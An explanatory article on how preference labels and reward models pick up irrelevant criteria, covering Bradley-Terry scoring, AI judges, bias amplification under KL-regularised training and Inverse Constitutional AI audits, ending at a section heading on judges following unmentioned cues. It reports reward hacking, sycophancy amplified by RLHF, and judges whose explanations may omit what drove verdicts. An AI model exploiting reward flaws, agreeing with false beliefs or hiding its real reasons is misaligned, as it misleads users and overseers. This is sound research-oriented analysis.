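# How AI preference labels and reward models pick up criteria irrelevant to the user's request

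## How preference labels become a reward, and what makes a criterion irrelevant

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned from a large body of text and can follow instructions. Developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that was judged better than an alternative. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. People supplied the first such labels, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many labels now come from another language model, called an AI judge.

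A label records a choice but usually not the reason for it. A judge may pick a story because it is funnier, or because the pet in it is a cat. A criterion is any describable property of answers that the labels follow, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is irrelevant, or "spurious" in the technical literature, if it makes no difference to how well an answer serves the request when everything that does matter is held fixed. The standard training procedure does not separate relevant criteria from irrelevant ones, so a model can learn to write about cats because its judge slightly preferred them.

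### From a label to a score to a trained model

Suppose a language model writes two stories for the prompt "Write a funny story about a pet", and a judge picks one. The developers store the prompt, both stories and the choice. Once they have tens or hundreds of thousands of these records, they train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score.

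*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers copy a language model that already follows instructions, keep the part that turns text into an internal list of numbers, and attach a small output layer that turns the list into a score. The copy retains whatever the list already encodes, including length and style, and Yang and colleagues warn that the reward model may inherit and amplify signals unrelated to quality.

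To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Conversely, if answer 1 wins a share p of comparisons, the implied score gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(score of winner − score of loser). Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

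The last step trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates good judgement, the policy can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy.

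### Who supplies the labels

In the early days of RLHF, human labels were the only workable kind. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this changed quickly as models improved and synthetic data became far cheaper and easier to revise. In the influential paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model to label which of two answers was less harmful. They wrote 16 principles for making this choice and called the list a constitution. For each comparison, the AI judge saw a conversation, one principle drawn at random, and two candidate answers marked A and B. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge gave to each letter as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a single reward model.

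Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained with this method less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone. But with too much training, the policy added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most hostile prompts. This was an early example of a criterion shaping answers to requests it didn't suit.

Human labellers have biases too. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers in an earlier Anthropic project rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant became evasive. But different people's biases can cancel out. Suppose two stories are equally good and only one is about a cat. If half of a labelling team picks the cat story 70% of the time and the other half picks it 30% of the time, the pooled rate is 50%, and the reward model learns no preference for or against cats. If a single AI judge picks the cat story 55% of the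 time, no other judge offsets its bias. More labels then make the bias easier for the reward model to pick up, because the standard error on that 55% falls from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels to 0.16 with 100,000.

Whether labellers' individual preferences cancel out depends on who the labellers are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. In their example, a college admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers lose almost nothing when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the few who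 need it lose a great deal when it doesn't, but the Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer.

Using several AI judges adds fewer independent votes than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each already answered by 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes among k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers that is much closer to preference labelling, they were equivalent to 1.99. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. Choosing judges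 from different companies doesn't help much, since the three pairs with the most closely correlated errors each combined models from different companies. Within one family, the errors can be almost perfectly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

These correlations are between mistakes on questions with a known answer, so they are indirect evidence about what judges do when neither response is better, though *CARE* (2026), a method for combining several judges, assumes that factors such as verbosity or formality can sway all of them at once.

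An AI judge's label can still be more accurate than a person's. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared models and human annotators at estimating how members of a demographic group would rate a comment for toxicity. A single model had lower error than a single annotator, with less bias and less noise, and one model estimate was worth three to five human labels. The problem with an AI judge arises at scale, because collecting more labels from it doesn't reduce whatever bias it has. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias.

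### Irrelevant to which request?

So far "irrelevant" has rested on intuition. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study of how a fix for one irrelevant criterion can push a policy onto another, give a definition that one can test. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and R(x, y) for the true quality of the answer. List the features of answers that one cares to track, φ₁ to φₖ: length, politeness, the presence of a cat. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

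the expected value of R(x, y), given x and every feature other than φᵢ, does not depend on φᵢ.

A feature is irrelevant if answers that differ in it, but share the same prompt and every other listed feature, have the same average quality. One cat story may still be better than one dog story, because only the averages have to match.

If a user asks for "a funny story about a pet", replacing the cat with a dog while keeping the jokes, length and plot serves them equally well, so the choice of animal is irrelevant. The same change would ruin the answer to "a story about my cat", because the animal is central to that request.

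Lamparth and colleagues classify a feature once for a whole collection of prompts and answers, which they call the audit distribution. If that collection includes requests for cat stories, a cat in the answer counts as relevant for every prompt in it. To judge whether the cat is relevant to one request, one has to narrow the collection to that prompt.

Requests that shift the standard in this way are common. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that a doctor and a layperson may be best served by different replies to the same medical question, and that good advice on etiquette varies from place to place. They note that human annotators choosing between two answers agree only about 65% of the time, and attribute much of the disagreement to context missing from the prompt. To test whether models take context into account,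 they built over 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some alternative context. Existing models did better with the context than without it, but sometimes failed to give it full weight. A reward model receives the prompt as input, so it could in principle reward cats only when the user asked for one, but it may instead learn to reward them regardless of the request.

The definition needs answers that differ in one feature and match in the rest, and these do not always exist. A very short answer has no room for forty exclamation marks, for example, so length and exclamation marks cannot vary independently. The definition also treats every feature as either relevant or irrelevant, with no degrees in between. It counts length as relevant because a longer answer is sometimes better for covering more, even though a reward model may reward length far more than the extra coverage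 deserves. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and describe their test as conservative, meaning that it flags too little. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe R, the true quality, and the preference labels that serve as evidence about it are themselves in doubt.

### Ties and coincidences

An irrelevant criterion can get into the score through ties. Suppose a judge comparing two stories has a constant lean, w, towards the one about cats, so that the cat story wins with probability σ(d + w), where d is its real advantage in quality. If w is 0.20 and the cat story is clearly better (d = 3), the lean raises its chance of winning from 95.3% to 96.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the two stories are equally good (d = 0), the cat story wins 55% of the time, and any pattern in the labels comes entirely from the lean. A judge can therefore do very well on a benchmark of clear-cut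 pairs and still have a preference that becomes noticeable only when the answers are close in quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a tie as a coin flip in their model of pooled labels, but a judge with a lean would pick one side more often than the other.

How developers record the label strongly affects the score gap that the reward model learns. Suppose the judge gives the cat story 55% on every tie. This is a mild preference if developers record it as a probability, but if they record a plain win for the likelier option, the cat story wins every tie. The score gap that best explains a 100% win rate is infinite (in practice, as large as the training allows). Bai and colleagues found that probabilities gave much better results than plain wins, which they attributed to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated. When they let the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities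 were close to 0 or 1, so they restricted them to the range from 40% to 60%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a score gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41, so the restriction also limited the gap that any one comparison could train the model toward.

The other way an irrelevant criterion can enter a reward model is by coincidence, or confounding. For example, a judge may not care about cats, but in every labelled pair the funny story has a cat and the dull one has a dog. A reward model could give 2 points for being funny and none for the cat, 1 point for each, or none for being funny and 2 for the cat. All three versions put the funny cat story ahead by 2 points and predict that it wins 88% of the time, so they fit the labels equally well. Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

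The three scorings make different predictions only for a pair missing from the data, a funny dog story against a dull cat story. The first scoring gives the dog story an 88% chance of being preferred, the even split gives it 50%, and the scoring that rewards only cats gives it 12%. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that preference data leaves the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Real data would usually include a few funny dog stories, and enough of them could in principle separate the effect of humor from the effect of cats. But when humor and cats almost always appear together, the result depends on a handful of examples. A more direct way to separate the two effects is to use a counterfactual pair, two versions of one story that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the animal.

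Ties and coincidences need different fixes. When ties are the cause, the judge has a bias, which a different judge or a better instruction might remove. When coincidences are the cause, the judge may be faultless and the problem is which stories were chosen, so replacing the judge would not help.

### How a small lean grows

A 55% preference sounds harmless, and if the policy simply copied its judge, 55% of its pet stories would feature cats. Training against a score can do much more than copy. The usual objective is to maximise

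average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of drifting. The policy that does best on this objective has an exact form, which Lamparth and colleagues use as their starting point:

policy(answer) ∝ reference policy(answer) × exp(score / β).

When two stories are otherwise equal, a story with a cat wins 55 to 45 over one without, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points. If all the stories are otherwise equally good, this difference multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(0.20 / β), which is (55/45) raised to the power 1/β. If half of the reference policy's stories have cats, the odds start at one to one. They rise to about 7.4 to one at β = 0.1, a share of 88%, and to about 55 to one at β = 0.05, a share of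 98%.

| β | Odds of a cat multiplied by | Share of cat stories, from 50% | Share of cat stories, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

The policy ends up with the judge's 55% only at β = 1. At lower values of β, the optimal policy exaggerates the judge's preference. The column that starts from 10% shows that the result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy never wrote about cats, the optimal policy wouldn't either, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

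This illustration makes the strong assumption that all the stories are equally good. The shares stay the same if quality varies but has the same distribution among cat stories as among the rest. If the best dog stories are better than the best cat stories, the reward for quality works against the cat bonus. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, and the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The cat bonus still does more than reduce variety, because a bonus of 0.20 puts a cat story ahead of any dog story that is better by less than 0.20.

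It also matters that the 55% holds on every pair. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a preference in the labels produces a gap in the reward model's scores. Only pairs that compare a story with a cat to one without count, and the result depends on the average log-odds of the cat story winning across those pairs. The average win rate can be above 50% even when the average log-odds are below zero. For example, if cats win 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten and 2% of the time on the tenth, they win 54% overall. But the near-certain loss on the tenth pair outweighs the mild advantage on the other nine, so the average log-odds are slightly below zero and the reward model gives cats no bonus.

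Developers sometimes skip the training and use the reward model directly through best-of-N selection, drawing N answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score. In the equal-quality example, this favors cat stories even more strongly, because only the order of the scores matters. With even a tiny bonus for cats, a cat story wins whenever the draw includes one. If half the stories feature cats and N = 4, a cat story wins 94% of the time.

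Shapira and colleagues tested the link between score gap and drift on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Sycophancy is a worse fault than a preference for cats because it makes the answer bad, but the mechanism is the same. For each question that included a user's false belief, they collected 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they applied best-of-N selection, the selected answers grew more sycophantic as N rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on questions where it favoured correction. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, which the experiment didn't have, but the drift was in the predicted direction.

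## Cats, T-shirt colours and lemon ice cream: recovering hidden rules from labels

Because preference labels rarely come with reasons, anyone who wants to know which criteria they follow has to work backwards. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, proposed using a language model for this. In constitutional AI, a judge starts with written principles and produces labels. The inverse problem starts with the labels and looks for the list of principles, c, that would

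maximise agreement(original labels, labels from a judge that follows c), with at most n principles in c.

Agreement is the share of pairs that have the same preferred answer in both sets of labels. The researchers also call the recovered list a constitution, although nobody wrote it in advance and the original labellers may never have followed it.

Nobody knows the true reasons behind real labels, so a recovered list of rules can't be checked. Findeis and colleagues therefore began with labels whose rules they had chosen.

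### Thirty pairs and three arbitrary rules

The first dataset was named "orthogonal" because its rules were meant to be ones that neither people nor language models would support or oppose on average. The rules were to prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, wrote ten pairs of answers for each rule.

For the pet pairs, the researchers asked the model for two funny stories of at most five sentences, one about a human and their cat and the other about a human and their dog. They then stored both stories under a prompt that mentions neither animal: "Please write a funny short story about a human and their pet." Each stored pair looks like two answers to the same open request, with the cat story preferred. For the T-shirts, the model gave a one-sentence reason to pick a shirt of a given colour, and the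 stored question was "Should I pick this blue t-shirt or the green one?" The researchers made the ice cream pairs the same way and stored them under "Which ice cream flavor should I pick?"

The animal is irrelevant to the stored request, as in the earlier example. For the other two rules, the colour or flavour is the whole answer, but nothing in the question favours one option over the other.

Two more datasets of 30 pairs each served as comparisons. In the "aligned" set, the preferred answer is true rather than false, helpful rather than useless, or polite rather than rude. In one pair, for example, the preferred answer gives the real capital of the United States, and the other invents a reason why the capital is Paris. The "unaligned" set contains the same pairs with every label reversed.

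### From labels to rules in five steps

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Generation. For each pair, a language model reads both answers, learns which one won, and suggests rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. Every rule begins "Select the response that". The model gets two different prompts, one of which tells it that the annotator was looking for bad answers. With a single prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled to propose both flattering and unflattering rules.
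2. Clustering. Many of these rules are near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups the rules whose numbers are close together.
3. Subsampling. The algorithm keeps one rule from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. Testing. A language model goes through the pairs again, this time without the labels. For every surviving rule it votes for the first answer, the second answer or neither. The algorithm compares the votes with the labels and counts how often each rule was correct, incorrect or not relevant.
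5. Filtering. Rules that don't help to reproduce the labels drop out, and so do rules that were relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, which was five in the main experiments.

To check the result, the researchers give the five rules to an AI judge. The judge must follow them where they apply and choose at random where they don't.

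The 10% threshold is meant to remove rules that fit only one or two examples. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, ran the algorithm on other data and found many such rules among the candidates. One was to prefer whichever response engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They regard the first step as the bottleneck, because it derives each rule from a single pair and the later steps don't rewrite the rules, only select among them. They revised the algorithm to prompt for more general rules and to keep the rule nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one.

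However, the threshold can discard irrelevant criteria that apply to few prompts. Each of the three orthogonal rules covers a third of its dataset, so it passes easily. In a general dataset, perhaps 1% of the prompts would ask for a story about a pet. The filter would discard a rule about cats even if the rule explained every label on those prompts. A reward model has no such threshold, so it could still learn the preference for cats.

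### How well the recovered rules reproduced the labels

Findeis and colleagues compared their judge with the same model asked only to pick the best output, and with PairRM, a 400-million-parameter reward model that reads the two answers together. The figures below measure agreement with the labels, and those for GPT-3.5-Turbo are averages over six runs.

| Judge or reward model | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned |
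|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no constitution | 37.8% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with recovered constitution | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, without testing and filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% |
| PairRM, untuned | 73.3% | 100% | 0% |
| PairRM, tuned on the same pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The recovered constitutions often came close to the real rules. In the best one for the orthogonal set, one rule was to select the response that "features a cat instead of a dog", and another mentioned lemon ice cream. Agreement ranged from 73.3% to 96.7% between runs. All these figures come from the same pairs the algorithm used to find the rules, so they show that it can summarise 30 labels but not that the summary would hold for new ones.

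Without testing and filtering, agreement on the orthogonal set was close to chance. A language model asked to explain a choice will always produce a plausible reason, and most of these reasons apparently had little to do with the hidden rule. One rule in the median constitution is to prefer "a humorous pet-owner interaction", which describes the dog stories just as well. Checking each reason against all 30 labels separates the useful ones from the rest.

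Agreement on the orthogonal set also rose with the number of rules, from 52.2% with one rule to 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. A judge that applied one correct rule perfectly and guessed at random on the other 20 pairs should average 67%, so either the single rule was a poor one or the judge disagreed with the labels on most of the other pairs.

The researchers trained tuned PairRM on the 30 pairs, used the same pairs to pick the best version, and then tested it on them. They warn that its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on unseen data. The model may have learned to prefer cats or just memorised which story or sentence won each pair. Still, on those pairs, 30 labels were enough to raise a reward model's agreement with labels that rewarded rudeness and falsehood from 0% to 100%.

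### Does 37.8% reveal a preference?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 37.8% agreement with the labels comes from six runs on the same pairs. It could suggest mild opposition to the three rules, with the judge leaning towards dogs, raspberry and whichever colour lost. The judge agreed with between 10 and 12 of the 30 labels in every run, but this only shows that it answered the same questions in much the same way each time, since the repeated runs added no new stories to the sample.

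A judge that tossed a fair coin for each of 30 pairs would agree with 11 or fewer labels about 10% of the time. It would agree with either 11 or fewer or 19 or more about 20% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, agreement with 11 of the 30 labels is therefore no evidence that a judge leans either way.

The untuned reward model, PairRM, gives more reason for suspicion. It agreed with 22 of the 30 labels, and random guessing would match 22 or more less than 1% of the time. Findeis and colleagues attribute this to a chance match between the model's preferences and their rules, which is plausible because the pairs are not 30 independent tests. They fall into three groups of ten, and every pair in a group has the same difference, so a model that always prefers lemon matches ten labels at once. If a model had a fixed preference on each of the three questions, and the researchers had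 picked their rules without knowing it, the model would score 0, 10, 20 or 30 depending on how many preferences happened to match the rules. Scores of 11 and 22 would then be unremarkable, even for a model with strong preferences on every question.

For the same reason, a score of 50% would not have shown that a judge was neutral. A judge that always chose cats, never chose the winning colour and split the ice creams evenly would also score 50%. Checking for neutrality would require separate results for each rule, but the published tables have only totals.

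The pairs also differ in more than the rule. In the example that Findeis and colleagues print, the cat story is about a game of hide and seek in which Mr. Whiskers ends up on top of the refrigerator and knocks down a stack of plates. In the dog story, Baxter drags his owner through a park after a squirrel and then sits in a puddle. The stories are not a counterfactual pair, so someone who prefers the first may like the cat, the plates or the pacing.

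Ten pairs per rule would be too few even if the stories matched perfectly. A judge with no preference would pick the cat in eight or more of ten pairs about 5% of the time. It takes about 400 pairs for the 55% preference in the earlier worked example to be two standard errors from 50%.

### A colour that changed sides

Findeis and colleagues state the second rule of the orthogonal set as green over blue in both the first and later versions of their paper, but none of the three constitutions they publish for this dataset favours green. The best one has two rules favouring blue, one mentioning "the color blue" and another describing blue as calming and versatile. The median constitution also favours the calming qualities of blue.

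The scores make it very likely that blue was the preferred colour in the labels. The best constitution reached 96.7%, or 29 pairs out of 30. If the labels had favoured green, a judge following that constitution would have got most of the ten T-shirt pairs wrong and could hardly have scored much above 20 out of 30. The filtering step would also have removed a rule that contradicted the labels. The templates used to write the answers also suggest that blue was preferred. They list the preferred option first in the other two cases, cat before dog and lemon before raspberry, and they list blue before green.

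The simplest explanation is an error in the description of the rule. The README for the code of *Inverse Constitutional AI* doesn't mention the mismatch. Findeis and colleagues also write that skipping the removal of duplicate rules improved agreement on the orthogonal set, but their table shows it falling from 86.7% to 80.0%. Neither error affects the agreement scores, which depend on the labels, not on how the researchers described them. But the colour matters to anyone interpreting 37.8% as a dislike of green.

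The mismatch is, in a way, a small success for the method, because the recovered rules matched the labels better than the written description did.

### Unseen pairs and an unrelated constitution

Findeis and colleagues ran a harder test on human labels from AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of answers, each labelled by four people. In each run, they used 65 pairs to find the rules and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, agreed with 72.6% of the original labels without a constitution and 68.5% with one, so the short list of rules was a cruder guide to those labels than the model's own judgement.

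They then reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with only 26.9% of the reversed labels without a constitution, but with 66.4% when given one made of recovered rules. These rules favoured answers with nonsensical logic or abrupt endings, and GPT-4o mostly followed them. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed at 39.5% with the same constitutions. PairRM, which had adapted well to the 30 synthetic pairs, improved only from 35.4% to 38.5% on unseen pairs after tuning. This makes it more likely that its perfect scores on the synthetic sets came largely from memorising.

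Whether 66% or 70% is a good score depends on how well a judge would do with rules unrelated to the data. Henneking and Beger measured this by giving a judge an unrelated constitution, adapted from the orthogonal set and including the preference for cats over dogs, and testing that judge on three other datasets.

| Test data | Original algorithm | Best revised version | Unrelated constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
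| Answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Anthropic's human labels on harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

On the first dataset, the judge scored 62.5% with rules that gave it almost no useful information. Henneking and Beger suspect that it tended to avoid the harmful answers despite being told to consider only the rules. On the human harmlessness labels, the recovered constitution scored only four points higher than the unrelated one, so most of its advantage over random guessing probably came from the judge's existing preferences. The two answers in these pairs are often so similar that the researchers themselves struggled to guess the hidden labels.

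Small differences also complicate rule recovery because a pair with nearly equal answers still has a winner, and the algorithm will try to fit a rule to the result. Henneking and Beger warn that this can produce incorrect rules, and for the second dataset they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This filter produces cleaner rules, but it also hides a judge's irrelevant leanings, which have the most influence on near-ties.

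### Thirteen thousand real preferences

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases in existing datasets. They generated and tested 400 candidate rules on 1,000 pairs, half from Chatbot Arena and half from PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better answer. PRISM contains conversations on values and controversial topics, annotated by 1,396 people from varied backgrounds. The researchers hand-picked the rules that looked like biases, including some that applied to very few pairs. They then tested these rules on 13,253 pairs from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and AlpacaEval, using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the votes.

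In the table below, the first number is accuracy, the share of relevant pairs on which the rule predicted the preferred answer. The number in brackets is relevance, the share of all pairs to which the rule applied. An accuracy below 50% means that labellers tended to choose the answer the rule did not predict.

| Rule (paraphrased): prefer the answer that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
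| is too long | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| repeats itself | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| takes a firm position and leaves out nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of informing the user | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

The rule for numbered lists has the highest accuracy, but length may matter more overall because it applies to nearly every pair. The algorithm ranks rules by correct votes minus incorrect ones, which reflects both accuracy and the number of pairs a rule applies to. On PRISM, this margin is about 15% of all pairs for the rule on overlong answers and about 8% for the rule on numbered lists. On AlpacaEval, the preference for length is too small to distinguish from chance, since 52.2% of about 520 pairs is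 only one standard error above half.

In the first row, GPT-4o-mini was probably picking the longer answer, so the result shouldn't be read as a taste for bloated answers. A rule about overly lengthy responses can't literally apply to 97% of pairs, but under the testing prompt the model had to vote on every rule even when unsure. Redundant answers lost about 60% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65% on PRISM. Labellers seem to have liked longer answers but disliked padding, as one would expect if they preferred length partly for what the extra words contained. The PRISM result is still notable because the dataset's creators had instructed the models to keep their answers short.

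Labellers favoured neutrality on PRISM and rejected it on Chatbot Arena, while on AlpacaEval the neutrality rule applied to only about 14 pairs. Neither preference is obviously a bias. PRISM's conversations are about contested topics, where a balanced answer may be what the request calls for. On Chatbot Arena, people who asked for information may have voted against models that hedged. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that the preference for a definitive stance could be a reaction to models that qualify everything they write.

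### A rule that predicts a label need not have caused it

Findeis and colleagues state that their method does not establish causes. If one rule reproduces most of the labels, others may do so equally well, and the labellers may have used none of them. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

The sample record in the code's documentation happens to show how easily this arises. The prompt asks for a short story about a pet. One answer is about a cat on moonlit rooftops, and the other is about a golden retriever who finds a toy in a park. The human labeller preferred the cat story. Two recovered rules match that choice, one based on a sense of mystery and the other on a more adventurous setting. The labeller may have chosen the story for either reason, or because it was about a cat, and one label isn't enough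 to tell which.

This problem is built into another of the paper's experiments. Earlier research on PRISM had found that annotators born in one region ranked Mistral-7b, a small French model, higher than other annotators did. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues selected 30 pairs in which someone from this group had preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's, and ran the algorithm on them. The resulting constitutions consisted mostly of rules favouring concise answers. A judge using them agreed with 77.2% of the labels, compared with 58.3% without a constitution.

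Mistral-7b wrote the winning answer in all 30 pairs because the researchers chose them that way, so the rule about brevity may describe Mistral-7b's style rather than the group's preferences. Any habit that set Mistral-7b's answers apart from the others would predict these labels, whatever the annotators cared about. If its answers tend to be short and the group preferred them for the opinions in them, the algorithm would still have recovered a rule about brevity. Pairs in which the group rejected Mistral-7b's answer would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers excluded them.

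The researchers argue that a troubling rule deserves attention even without proof that anyone used it. A reward model is trained only on the prompts, answers and labels, so it may infer the same rule as the algorithm. On PRISM, the answer with a numbered list won 71.6% of the time when the rule applied. If the list alone accounted for this in a reward model's scores, it would add ln(71.6/28.4), or about 0.92 points, more than four times the bonus produced by a 55% preference for cats. If the lists won because they accompanied more complete answers, the labellers made no mistake, yet the reward model could still learn to reward the numbering.

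Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of biases about gender or minorities in these datasets, but they caution that this doesn't show the biases are absent. Such biases may affect only a small part of the data, whereas the method favours rules that apply widely. They also often coincide with other explanations.

### Audits that do not begin with a guess

In Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model knows which answer won when it proposes a rule, so it may rationalise the result. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use a different method, WIMHF, to find the differences between answers. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each input with a few active features from a much larger set, to embeddings of the answers' text. Because only a few features are active at a time, many of them correspond to something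 a person can name. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier description of the approach, gives the example of an answer with several paragraphs with headers. A second step then selects the features that predict which answer won. Across six datasets, just 5 to 10 features accounted for much of the signal in the preferences.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* extends this to seven datasets and distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators expressed, which an agreement score does not separate. If both stories in every pair are about cats, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer cats to dogs. Pairing a cat story with a dog story makes that preference measurable, even if the annotators turn out not to have one. When a developer finds no sign of a bias, it may be because the annotators never had a choice on that point.

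Movva and colleagues report that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. This goes beyond prediction, because changing the labels changed the outcome, which shows that those labels affected what a model learned. Why the users voted this way is still unknown. They may have wanted toxic content, or they may have been annoyed by refusals and accepted whatever the other model wrote.

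*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes further in testing whether a model relies on a pattern, although mainly with text classifiers. It also uses a language model to propose patterns, but that model doesn't see the labels and must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The code gives the same result every time, whereas the votes in Inverse Constitutional AI depend on how a language model interprets the rule. However, some criteria, such as neutrality, are much harder to check with code than whether a text contains the word "cat".

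The next stage guards against rules that fit the labels only by chance. If one tests 400 worthless rules, each relevant to 100 pairs, about 11 will reach 60% accuracy or more. Ravuru and Srivastava correct statistically for the number of patterns tested and require each pattern to pass again on data they had set aside. Findeis and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in their audit of real preferences. They found candidate rules on 1,000 pairs and measured them again on a much larger collection.

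For the classifiers, a third stage tests whether a pattern in the text affects their predictions. One such pattern is the word "never" in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by a statistically significant amount, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier was using the pattern.

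They tried ten patterns on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT had relied on. Both models' training data contained the same correlations, so auditing the data alone could not have predicted this difference. On sentiment classification, they found no patterns that the models relied on, and correcting for the patterns anyway did not help. For the MNLI models, retraining with balanced examples raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words.

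Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and again found understandable spurious correlations. They used only the discovery and statistical stages there, so the correlations describe the benchmark, and a given reward model may rely on all of them or on none. Testing this would require editing the answers and having the reward model score the original and edited versions.

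## AI judges that follow cues they do not mention

Developers can ask an AI judge to explain its choices instead of reconstructing its criteria from labels. If the explanations named whatever drove the verdicts, a developer could read a few hundred of them and see whether cats kept coming up. To test how reliable the explanations are, researchers add a cue to the judge's prompt, measure how much it changes the verdicts, and check whether the explanations mention it.

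### Swapping the tags on two answers

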